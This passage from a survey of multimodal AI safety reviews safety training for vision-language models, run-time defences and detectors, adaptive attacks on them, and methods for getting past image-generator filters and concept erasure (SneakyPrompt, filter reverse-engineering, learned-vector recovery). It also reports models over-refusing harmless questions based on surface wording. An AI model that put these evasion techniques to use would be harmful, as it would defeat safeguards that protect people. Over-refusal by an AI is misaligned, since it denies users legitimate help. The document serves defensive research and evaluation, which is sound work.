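Text-only training eliminated compliance with typed requests but barely changed the results with pictures. This strongly supports the data explanation, but the harmful instruction in the second column is typed, so the model could have refused it without understanding the picture. Both extra rounds also included 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own training data, most of which involve pictures. In the text-only round, nearly every example with a picture therefore called for a helpful answer, which may have taught the model to answer whenever a picture was present.

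The ordinary examples were meant to prevent over-refusal. After training on VLGuard alone, the model answered only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 91.2%. Adding the ordinary examples raised this to 80.8%, higher than Vicuna's 74.0%, and 5,000 text-only examples worked as well. The safety training also generalised somewhat, since a model trained on 500 VLGuard images with no privacy examples still refused every harmful privacy image in the test.

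### Refusing by the first word

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found one reason VLGuard's results looked almost too good. More than 80% of its harmless questions began with "What", while only harmful ones began with "Share". A model can reduce its training loss by learning these associations without assessing the request.

To test this, the researchers reworded harmful questions to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share". They tried three rewordings of each harmful question and one of each harmless question, and counted a harmful question as a success if any of its rewordings worked. They also tested two kinds of unlearning, which changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces unwanted material. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

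| Training | Harmful questions answered | After rewording | Harmless questions refused | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VLGuard, mixed in | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| VLGuard, extra round | 0.23 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 |

Repeated attempts explain part of the rise in harmful answers. With a single rewording, the rate for the mixed version was 24.66%. The judge also counted any answer related to the harmful question as unsafe, so some of these answers may have been harmless. But rewordings that didn't begin with "What" remained ineffective, and hiding "What" from the model sharply raised the probability of a refusal. The increase in refusals of harmless questions is even harder to explain any other way, because it took only one rewording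 and the untrained model didn't change.

LLaVA also refused more harmless questions from SPA-VL, a different safety dataset, after VLGuard training. Its refusal rate rose from 14.72% to 68.68%, without any rewording of the questions.

These findings weaken the case that VLGuard taught LLaVA to recognise harm in pictures. FigStep's typed instruction is to fill in a list, so the trained model may have refused partly because of that wording. Chen and colleagues report that rewording was also highly effective on FigStep. Testing the trained model on FigStep-style pictures of harmless lists would show how much of the 0% success rate is due to caution about the format.

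In RMU, the researchers avoided refusal labels and trained the model to turn harmful inputs into meaningless internal vectors:

loss = ‖M(x) − c · v‖²

Here M(x) is the vector at a chosen layer, v is a fixed random vector, and c is a scale factor. A second loss preserves normal behaviour on harmless examples. NPO instead makes the model less likely to produce the unsafe examples.

Both methods resisted rewording much better than fine-tuning did, but they changed the form a safe answer took. The RMU model refused only 4.75% of the original harmful questions and gave irrelevant answers to 93.96%. Irrelevant answers withhold the harmful information but give someone who needs help no explanation or warning. The model's accuracy on a standard test of questions about pictures also fell, from 78.53% to 77.04%.

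The team also tested resistance to GCG, the gradient-based text attack, which succeeded only 2.26% of the time on the RMU model and 5.54% on the model with VLGuard mixed in. However, they computed the added text on the original LLaVA with a single harmful example, so they tested an attack transferred from another model rather than one optimized against the repaired models. A developer could also try the simpler repair of rewriting the training questions so that harmful and harmless ones begin in the same ways.

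### Preferences and text-only unlearning

In preference training, each example has a preferred answer and a rejected one. SPA-VL is a large collection of such examples, consisting of an image, a safety-related question and two answers. Hu and colleagues tested LLaVA models trained on 30,000 of them by two methods. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

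where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ that under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts to differences. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The other method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), first trains a separate model to score answers and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores.

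Preference training with pictures still requires somebody to collect pictures and answers. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether text could be enough. They reasoned that every input reaches the same language model, so a language model that has unlearned harmful output should be safe whatever the input. They changed only that part of the VLM and combined three losses:

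total loss = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_same

L_harm is the loss on a harmful answer. Its minus sign makes training increase this loss, which makes the answer less likely. L_refuse trains the model to refuse the same question. L_same penalises differences from the original model's predictions on normal questions.

They tested the result on Shayegani and colleagues' disguised pictures and on miniJailBreakV, a mixed collection. The table gives training times and attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 7B.

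| Training | Disguised pictures (%) | miniJailBreakV (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69 | 37.50 | – |
| Unlearning from text | 7.52 | 1.79 | 2.21 |
| Unlearning from FigStep | 28.47 | 21.03 | 14.71 |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 61.11 | 38.22 | 13.68 |
| Fine-tuning on varied image attacks | 7.86 | 6.79 | 14.26 |

The researchers concluded that unlearning with pictures adds nothing useful, but the variety of the training data may explain this result. FigStep is a small set with a single attack format, while their text data covered many kinds of harm. Fine-tuning on varied image attacks came within 0.34 percentage points of text-only unlearning on the disguised pictures. The researchers also say that the range of harms matters more than whether the data include pictures.

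Accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures stayed at about 68%, but the main tests didn't measure refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Tests whose text gives the harm away

Hu and colleagues noticed that text-only training did surprisingly well on tests meant for images, and suspected that the typed questions revealed the harm. They used a guard model to judge four test sets with and without the pictures. One set was based on FigStep's questions, but its typed questions repeated what the pictures said, unlike those in the original FigStep attack. In that set, the guard model flagged 54.8% of the picture-question pairs, and in 54.4% of all pairs it flagged both the pair and the question alone. The difference between these two figures was below one percentage point in all four sets, so a model could have refused nearly every flagged pair without looking at the picture.

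They built VLSBench to remove this clue. They used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful questions to sound harmless, and paired each question with an image that supplied the missing meaning. GPT-4o and then the researchers checked the final pairs. The next table compares LLaVA-1.5 7B's results on the older FigStep-based set, VLSBench and MM-Vet, a test of general ability. The first two columns give the percentage of safe answers.

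| Training | FigStep-based set | VLSBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.61 | 6.60 | 29.82 |
| Text fine-tuning | 96.40 | 13.99 | 30.64 |
| Text DPO | 90.60 | 13.99 | 30.22 |
| VLGuard | 99.20 | 21.26 | 25.77 |
| SPA-VL, DPO | 96.60 | 27.01 | 27.43 |
| SPA-VL, PPO | 96.40 | 35.47 | 17.93 |

All five kinds of training looked successful on the older set. On VLSBench, training with pictures did better than training on text alone, but even the best method left nearly two-thirds of answers unsafe, and it had the lowest score for general ability. Training on text alone was therefore not enough when the harm depended on the picture, and neither was training on a few thousand VLGuard examples or 30,000 SPA-VL preferences.

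Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning method did worse than their paper suggested. When Hu and colleagues applied it, the model scored 99.80% on the FigStep-based set but zero on MM-Vet because it repeated itself. The earlier check on picture questions may have missed this because it measured short answers. A later text-unlearning method avoided this problem and scored 26.74 on MM-Vet, but it scored only 11.72% on VLSBench.

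The case against text-only training is weaker for a better model. Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe answers to 13.77% of VLSBench without further safety training, 67.42% after text fine-tuning and 78.39% after fine-tuning on VLGuard. Text fine-tuning alone produced about five-sixths of VLGuard's gain. Qwen2-VL may be better at connecting a picture with a question, which would help refusals learned from text carry over more easily.

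Both versions may also have become more cautious about everything. VLSBench contains only harmful pairs, so a model that attached a warning to every answer would get a perfect score. Fine-tuning on VLGuard lowered Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score from 53.76 to 30.27, while text fine-tuning lowered it to 46.51. To measure real progress, a benchmark would also need matching harmless pairs, as in the earlier example with a cake and a grenade.

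### Adversarial training of the whole model

Training on ordinary harmful pictures doesn't fully protect a model from adversarial images, which are computed to make it comply with harmful requests. Zong and colleagues found that Qi and colleagues' adversarial images still made VLGuard-trained models more harmful, though these models remained safer than the originals. *SpeechGuard* found that adversarial changes to recordings nearly always overcame speech models' safety training.

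Developers can extend adversarial training, the method behind robust encoders, from the encoder to the rest of the VLM. In its simplest form, the goal for harmful inputs is to

minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p(refusal | x + δ, q)

where θ stands for the weights in training, x for the picture and q for the question. The inner search looks for the small change that makes refusal least likely, and the training step then makes refusal more likely despite that change. If the search takes ten gradient steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

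Li and colleagues describe two versions from 2025 in their survey of multimodal safety. ProEAT trains both the projection layer and the language model on attacked inputs. Adversary-aware DPO adds attacks to preference training, changing either the pixels or the model's internal vectors. It also adversarially trains the reference model, π₀ in the formula above, because DPO measures every change relative to that model and an ordinary one would itself be vulnerable to the attacks.

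Either version can teach a model to resist attacks like those it was trained on. As with robust encoders, neither objective covers images altered by more than ε or plain pictures of a written request, so a developer would also need to train on ordinary harmful pictures and harmless examples.

### Why the cost grows with each kind of input

A model that accepts text, images, sound and video can receive them in 15 combinations (2⁴ − 1, since at least one must be present). A fifth kind of input would raise this to 31. The number of possible meanings grows faster. A hundred questions and a hundred pictures form 10,000 pairs, and adding a hundred recordings makes a million triples. A harmless question and a harmless picture can be harmful together, so a developer can't determine the right response to a pair by labelling its parts separately.

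Chakraborty and colleagues argue for text-only training, pointing out that each new kind of input requires its own data, adds computation, and creates new ways to split a request across inputs. In their experiments, training with pictures took about six times as long as training on text, probably in part because each picture adds hundreds of tokens to a short question.

Developers don't need to label a million triples if models generalise. VLGuard's privacy test suggests that models can generalise to a new category of harm, but the VLSBench results show that the same training helps much less when the danger comes from combining the question and picture rather than from the question itself. The most useful new examples are therefore probably pairs in which changing only the picture, or only the question, changes the right answer. Such pairs would also make it harder for a model to rely on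 the first word.

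## Cleaning, captioning and screening inputs at run time

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may be unable to retrain it, but it can add defences that work while the model is in use. Some alter the pixels before the model receives them, and others turn the picture into text. A third kind leaves the picture unchanged and influences whether the model answers, by adding a warning to the prompt or checking the request separately. No single defence suits every attack, because a fragile pattern of pixels and a clearly written request need different treatment.

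### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification alters a picture so as to destroy any adversarial pattern while keeping what a person would notice. Qi and colleagues tested a method called DiffPure, which first mixes the picture with random noise:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

Here x is the picture, η is the noise, and α sets how much of each is in the mix. A diffusion model, in this case the open image generator Stable Diffusion, then removes the noise. It has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it should restore the panda but not the faint pattern that the noise masked.

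The researchers applied this to the images they had computed for MiniGPT-4 and repeated their test of toxic text continuation. The table gives the percentage of continuations that were toxic. With a harmless image, it was 34.8%.

| Attack budget | Not purified | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
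| ε = 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

At ε = 16/255, the best setting removed 16.1 of the 18.8 percentage points the attack had added. The other two settings each removed at most a third. The best amount of noise differed between attacks, and a defender doesn't know which attack is coming. Medium noise would have been a good choice for all four images, but this was harder to know before the test.

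Purification can't do much about legible words. Letters are large, high-contrast shapes that are common in ordinary pictures, so a diffusion model trained on such pictures is unlikely to remove them as damage. Noise strong enough to erase a written request would also erase the menu or street sign that an honest user wants the multimodal model to read. Heavy random noise barely affected FigStep, the attack that writes requests as list titles. The coarse, letter-like shapes in UltraBreak's image might also survive purification, since Cui and colleagues designed them to withstand rotation and resizing.

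Purification also protects only the services that use it. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who downloads an open model can run it without the purifier.

### Replacing the picture with a caption

If a model refuses typed requests more reliably than pictures, a developer can turn the picture into text. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, built a defence called ECSO on this idea. It needs no training and uses the VLM itself for every step:

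1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The software asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. If the model says no, the user gets the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption of the picture, with the user's question in view.
4. The model answers the question again from the caption alone, with an added instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Two observations led to this design. On VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed questions paired with harmless pictures that the questions didn't need, four of the five VLMs tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the pictures, all five did so close to 100% of the time. The models were also better at judging whether answers were safe than at writing safe ones. LLaVA-1.5 7B classified 1,000 of its own answers, half of them unsafe, with over 95% accuracy.

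The next table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers that were harmless on eight scenarios of *MM-SafetyBench*, which moves a question's key phrase into the picture.

| Picture | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Writing | 48.1 | 90.3 |
| Illustration and writing | 48.8 | 86.4 |

The two lower starting figures are averages across the eight scenarios. The paper prints 31.7% and 32.1% instead, which match neither the rows in its table nor the gains it reports. Gou and colleagues left out the benchmark's other five scenarios because even text-only models did badly on them.

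Captions may account for less of ECSO's improvement than the paper suggests. On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA's rate of harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%. The rate was still 85.6% when the model kept the picture alongside the caption, so most of the gain didn't depend on removing the picture. ECSO also did better than the same requests typed as plain text (81.9%), which the researchers attribute to the added instruction to be harmless. In VLSafe, however, the harm is in the typed question. Removing the picture mattered more on *MM-SafetyBench*, where the harm is in the picture. When the harm is only implied, a caption may not help at all. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, captions made one VLM slightly safer and another slightly less safe.

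A caption always loses detail. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about two elephants, and the answer depends on where they stand. A caption written for that question mentions their positions, but a general caption omits them and the model answers wrongly. ECSO limits the loss by captioning only when the self-check raises an alarm, which happened on 0% to 4.6% of ordinary questions, depending on the model and test. Accuracy on MMBench, a test of general ability, fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. But these tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are more likely to cause false alarms.

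A false alarm is less of a problem for the user under ECSO than under a filter that simply refuses, because the user still gets an answer. However, ECSO adds delay because it runs the model at least twice for every request and four times for suspicious ones.

### Adding a warning to the prompt

A defence that needs less computation adds a standing instruction telling the model to check both picture and text for harmful intent. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this against pictures that carry harmful content, such as FigStep's. One version uses a fixed, handwritten prompt. In the other, a second language model repeatedly rewrites that prompt, using a small set of malicious examples, to produce a pool of prompts for different kinds of attack. The software then picks the prompt whose examples each new request most resembles.

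*MMJ-Bench* (2024), an independent comparison of attacks and defences, tested both versions on six open models with *MM-SafetyBench*. The average attack success rate fell from 22.2% to 3.5% with the fixed prompt and to 2.0% with the adaptive one. The adaptive prompt did better on Qwen-VL, where 1.1% of attacks succeeded compared with 6% for the fixed prompt, but worse on LLaVA-1.6, where the rates were 2.9% and 0.5%.

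Constant warnings can make a model refuse harmless requests. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes how the adaptive version can avoid this by adding no warning when a request isn't similar enough to any of its malicious examples. But a new kind of attack may also resemble none of the examples, and so get no warning. Even a prompt that is always present may not work against new attacks. For example, a prompt designed against FigStep did little against Wang, He and colleagues' video attack.

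### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that classifies a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, from 2024, classifies pictures together with the accompanying text, which is necessary for detecting compositional attacks. Some guard models from 2025 write out their reasoning before classifying. Others, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, check an answer while the main model is still generating it and can stop the generation partway.

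*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (December 2025) argues that guard models use a lot of memory and time, especially when they reason, and that input and output filters tend to recognise only the attacks they were built for. In one of its tests, LLaVaGuard had an AUROC of 75.5%, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless input about three times in four, compared with 50% for random guessing.

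That result comes from one test of one guard. Guards for other kinds of input can be fast. VoiceShield was fast on speech, but it protected well against only some attacks.

A guard that checks the model's answer has an advantage against requests disguised with a cipher or computed image, because a useful harmful answer usually has to state the harmful information. An attacker can try to get the answer encoded as well, which makes it harder to check.

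### Detectors that read the model's internal vectors

Another way to screen a request is to look at the model's internal vectors just before it starts to answer. The representational scoring method in the December 2025 paper takes the vector of the last input token from a middle layer. A small network compresses it from about 4,000 values to 256, having learned to place harmful and harmless examples far apart. One version of the detector, KCD, then compares two distances:

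score = ‖z − h₅₀‖ − ‖z − m₅₀‖

Here z is the compressed vector, h₅₀ is its 50th-nearest neighbour among harmless examples, and m₅₀ is its 50th-nearest among malicious ones. A high score means the request is closer to the malicious examples. The other version, MCD, models each set of examples as a bell-shaped cloud and measures distance in units of the cloud's spread.

Comparing the two distances addresses a weakness of detectors trained only on harmless inputs, which can mistake anything unfamiliar for an attack. In a test of one such detector, JailDAM, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 94.9% to 56.9% when the researchers added unfamiliar harmless inputs, including questions about medical images.

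The main test of the new detectors, KCD and MCD, used a type of attack absent from their training data. The table gives average percentages. For each new detector, the results come from the layer with the fewest false alarms. JailGuard compares the model's answers to several altered copies of the input, GradSafe examines gradients, and HiddenDetect examines internal vectors.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6: attacks caught | LLaVA-1.6: harmless inputs flagged | Qwen2.5-VL: attacks caught | Qwen2.5-VL: harmless inputs flagged |
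|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 86.0 | 35.3 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| GradSafe | 96.9 | 64.9 | 85.1 | 44.7 |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9 | 16.8 | 85.4 | 37.3 |
| KCD | 94.1 | 10.1 | 96.1 | 17.8 |
| MCD | 97.2 | 15.2 | 98.2 | 24.2 |

JailGuard raises some false alarms because it rotates pictures. Rotating a photograph can change the correct answer to a harmless question, and the software treats that change as a sign of attack.

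KCD added 0.026 seconds (4%) and MCD 0.036 seconds (5.5%) to a model run of 0.64 seconds. Both work before the model writes anything, so blocking a request saves the computation needed to generate an answer. Neither could detect attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers added five to ten examples of them to the training data.

Even KCD would raise enough false alarms to be hard to manage in a real product. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 requests, KCD on LLaVA would catch 94 of the 100 attacks and flag about 10,090 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The operator can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for flagging requests, but the detector will then miss more attacks.

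Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, report much better figures from a detector trained without any attacks. For each layer of the VLM, they trained a simple classifier on 100 pairs of plainly safe and plainly unsafe requests to estimate from that layer the probability that a request is unsafe. They then trained a second network, using only safe requests, to compress and rebuild the list of probabilities across layers. This network rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so the detector flags requests that produce a large error.

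With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, this detector caught at least 99.8% of each of five attacks on three VLMs. JailGuard's average detection rates at the same setting were between 1.5% and 20.9%. The new detector took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input, while JailGuard took 15 to 21 seconds.

The harmless inputs in that test all came from one collection, SEED-Bench, which probably made the test too easy. On the more varied MM-Vet v2, the average AUROC fell from 99.99% to between 96.8% and 98.2%. The average error for harmless MM-Vet inputs also exceeded the researchers' recommended alarm threshold on all three models (0.107 against 0.075 on LLaVA, for example), so the detector would flag a fair number of them in practice. Scores for older detectors also vary with the test. GradSafe's AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL was 95.3% in Liang and colleagues' main test but 72.0% in the December 2025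 paper.

According to Liang and colleagues, these detectors work because successful attacks still leave traces of the unsafe request in the model's middle layers. The detectors therefore depend on the model representing the danger internally. For example, a detector that relied on the direction linked to refusal would get little signal from Azulay and colleagues' object-replacement pictures.

An operator can also change the model's internal vectors, not just read them. In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) push the vectors away from harmful directions while the model answers. They report that this also works on unseen attacks, including computed images, pictures with harmful content and text-only jailbreaks.

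### Which defence suits which attack

The table summarises the results above and, where nobody has run the test, what the design of each defence suggests.

| Defence | Computed image | Request written in a picture | Harm only in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | Removes most of the effect of known images | Little or no help | Little or no help |
| Captioning (ECSO) | Untested | Large gain | Helps if the caption reveals the danger |
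| Protective prompt (AdaShield) | Not designed for it | Large gain | Depends on the model making the connection |
| Guard model | May catch the typed request or the answer | Helps if the guard reads the words | Helps if it judges picture and text together |
| Internal detector | Catches most known attacks | Catches most known attacks | Fails if the model hasn't registered the danger |

An operator can combine several of these methods, but *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) still reported a 52.8% success rate on commercial models with defences in place.

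### Why fixed attacks are a weak test

Most results in this area come from testing defences against attacks that predate them. Such tests show that a defence disrupts those particular inputs, but computed patterns are easy to disrupt. Faint noise defeated Carlini and Wagner's attack on a speech recogniser, for example, until they accounted for noise when computing it.

An adaptive attacker can do the same with purification. Write P(x, η) for the purified picture, where η is the random noise, and L for the loss that falls as the model becomes likelier to comply. The attacker then looks for the change δ that will

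minimise the average over η of L(P(x + δ, η))

by drawing many samples of noise and averaging the gradients. Against a detector, the attacker can add the alarm score s to the loss and minimise L(x + δ) + λ · s(x + δ), where λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't anticipate attacks on the internal vectors themselves, and Qi and colleagues warn that more delicate adaptive attacks might defeat DiffPure.

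Both calculations require gradients, which users of a closed service don't have. They can still try repeatedly, and randomised defences such as DiffPure may even help them, because these add new noise each time someone submits the same picture, giving the attack another chance to work.

A defence can be useful even if an adaptive attack eventually beats it, because it may force the attacker to use more computation, change the input more visibly or send enough requests to attract attention. To measure this, researchers need to attack the model and its defence as one system, then report how much effort a successful attack took and how many harmless requests the defence blocked. A failed adaptive attack is little evidence that a defence works if the attack was weak, as the early text attacks on Vicuna were.

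## Safety filters and concept erasure in image and video generators

When an image or video generator produces a forbidden picture, the picture itself is usually the harm. A fake nude of a colleague can humiliate her even if the anatomy is wrong. By contrast, the harm from a chatbot's answer to a forbidden question depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the user could have found it elsewhere and what the user does with it. An image filter can examine the finished picture directly, but it can't determine from the pixels whether the person shown exists or has consented.

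### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can put a safeguard in four places, and they differ in how easily a user can remove it.

| Place | What the developer does | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out pictures of a subject | Someone who retrains the model on such pictures |
| Prompt filter | Blocks requests before generation | Anyone who runs the model on their own computer |
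| Model weights | Changes the model so that it avoids a subject | Someone who retrains it or can feed vectors into it directly |
| Output filter | Blocks finished pictures | Anyone who runs the model on their own computer |

Filtering the training data takes a lot of computation and doesn't fully prevent explicit output. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests. Version 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 2.0, whose developers had removed explicit pictures from the training data, still produced 417. Training it took 150,000 hours of processor time, and users complained that the filtering had made its pictures worse.

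### Stable Diffusion's hidden list

Stable Diffusion's first public release included an output filter with almost no documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code that it passes each finished picture through CLIP's image encoder f and blocks picture x if

cos(f(x), cᵢ) > τᵢ for any i from 1 to 17

Here each cᵢ is the CLIP vector of a forbidden concept and τᵢ is its threshold. The developers had published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran long lists of candidate words through CLIP's text encoder and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two.

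All 17 concepts that the filter checked for concerned sex or nudity. Violent and gory pictures got through without any trick because the filter didn't check for them. The filter also lowered its thresholds when a picture resembled any of three further concepts, all representing children. This made it stricter about sexual pictures of children, but it still didn't block violent ones.

Users could bypass the filter for sexual images by adding unrelated details to the scene they described, which moved the image's CLIP vector away from the forbidden concept. In one of the paper's examples, about half of the images got through. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless images of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman.

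### An automated search for prompts that pass

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, automated the search for prompts that get past a filter. Their software replaces the words that trigger the filter with invented strings that the generator still interprets in much the same way. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the strings. If the filter blocks an attempt, the software receives a small penalty. Otherwise its reward is

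cos(vector of the new picture, vector of the original request)

The reward is needed because a prompt that passes the filter is useless to the attacker if the image no longer shows the forbidden content. The software needs only the target's responses and a public text encoder, so it also works on closed services.

Across six filters on Stable Diffusion, the attack succeeded on an average of 96.37% of requests, using about 15 queries per request. It succeeded on every request against the original filter and on 78.84% against a text classifier, the most resistant of the six. On DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 generator, whose filter the researchers couldn't inspect, it succeeded on 57.15% of requests, using about 24 queries per request. One of the six Stable Diffusion filters blocked only cats and dogs, so the researchers could demonstrate the method without explicit pictures.

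Prompts that got past a text filter once always got past it again, because the filter checks only the words. Against Stable Diffusion's filters that check the picture, reused prompts worked 59% to 72% of the time, because each run produces a different picture. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) notes that invented words make such attacks easier to detect, and describes later methods that rewrite the whole request in ordinary language.

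### Steering the noise prediction away from a concept

Anyone running an openly released model can delete its safety filter from the code. Gandikota and colleagues therefore tried to build the safeguard into the weights with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD is a form of concept erasure, which changes a generator's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style.

A diffusion model can predict the noise in a half-finished picture with or without the user's text, and the difference between the two predictions is the text's contribution. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy so that

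ε_new(x, c) ≈ ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the name of the unwanted concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The frozen copy predicts ε(x, c) with the name and ε(x) without it. If the frozen copy predicts 0.30 for one value in the picture without the name and 0.50 with it, then with η = 1 the new model learns to predict 0.10. The name now lowers the prediction by 0.20 instead of raising it by that amount, which steers the picture away from the concept. Training takes 1,000 steps and needs only the name, not pictures.

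The effect depends on which weights the developer retrains. Retraining only the layers through which the prompt influences the picture removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist, and barely affects other styles. Retraining the remaining layers has a broader effect, so Gandikota and colleagues used this version for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. It cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, far below the 417 of the model trained on filtered data. Stronger settings removed more nudity but also damaged ordinary pictures:

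| Strength η | Reduction in nudity (%) | Loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 7 |
| 3 | 88 | 14 |
| 10 | 92 | 34 |

Whole classes of object were harder to erase. After the researchers tried to erase churches, a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%. Some pictures still showed the building but without its crosses.

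### Recovering what was erased

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users couldn't get around ESD even with access to the weights. Within months, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, showed otherwise. They left the erased model's weights unchanged and used a few example pictures of the concept to search for a vector v that could take the place of its name:

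v* = arg min over v of the average of ‖noise − ε_new(x, v)‖²

In each round, the software adds known noise to an example picture and adjusts v so that the model predicts that noise more accurately. A vector that does this well encodes what the example pictures have in common. The researchers tested this on seven methods, including ESD and two that only steer the model during generation. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, averaged over the seven methods.

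| Concept | Original model | After erasure | With the learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | 77.9 | 9.89 | 57.94 |
| Two film stars | 90.9 | 8.15 | 67.13 |

People's ratings of the resemblance to artists' styles rose from 1.31 to 3.7 out of 5. The paper's own figures include exceptions to its claim that the attack can fully circumvent all seven methods. Against the Forget-Me-Not method, the attack recovered 93.4% of parachutes but no churches or English springer spaniels.

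An attacker needs the model's weights, example pictures and a fair amount of computing power. The attacker also has to feed the vector into the model directly, because no typed word corresponds to it. With the same resources, an attacker could instead retrain the model on the pictures. Pham and colleagues excluded retraining because they wanted to know what the model still contained after erasure.

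The researchers argue that the concept was still in the model and that erasure had acted like a filter on the input, cutting the link between the concept's name and the ability to draw it. Because the learned vector might instead have brought the concept in from the example pictures, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of which never received examples of one digit. The search worked significantly worse for the missing digit. Vectors learned on erased models also worked on the original Stable Diffusion, which suggests that the erased and original models still represented the concept in similar ways.

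Hiding a concept may be enough for a hosted service whose users can only type prompts, provided that other wordings don't produce it. Hiding is much weaker protection for a model that anyone can download.

### Erasure methods and tests from 2025 and 2026

Erasure has become much faster. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor. Developers have also had to adapt erasure to new generators. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD doesn't work as designed on Stable Diffusion 3 because that model generates pictures by a different procedure, called flow matching. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in such models as a reinforcement learning problem.

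Other work examines how completely a concept is erased. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that erasing "vehicle" should also erase "car" and "red car", which tests that use only one name don't check. *AEGIS* (2026) found that erasing one expression of a concept doesn't remove all the information about it. Some methods therefore search for adversarial prompts during training and erase those too. *Concept Corrector* (2025) doesn't change the model's weights. It checks partly generated images instead, so it catches a concept however the user worded the request, but anyone running the model can switch it off.

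In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ran the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat or a dog, and identified internal features that responded more weakly in the erased models. They then added the original model's response back into the erased model while it generated pictures of new scenes.

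Depending on the erasure method, a detector found bicycles in 81% to 100% of these pictures and nudity in 48% to 77%. Changes of the same size to randomly chosen features usually had almost no effect. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters came back rarely or not at all. Monet's style never came back and Van Gogh's came back in at most 15% of pictures, but Seurat's came back in 55% to 94%.

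These rates somewhat overstate the test's success, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported the better result for each case. Some pictures contained only the texture or parts of the target. More fundamentally, the added signal came from the original model, so it may have supplied the concept instead of uncovering it. Failure to recover a concept is also weak evidence that it is gone. Pham and colleagues tested several styles, including Van Gogh's, and used learned vectors to recover erased styles after all seven erasure methods.

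### Video generators

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested four video generators with 4,400 prompts covering 12 kinds of risk. More than half came from real users. The table lists each generator's filters and the percentage of its videos that people judged unsafe for five of the risks.

| | Pika | Gen2 | Stable Video Diffusion | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Prompt | Output | Both | None |
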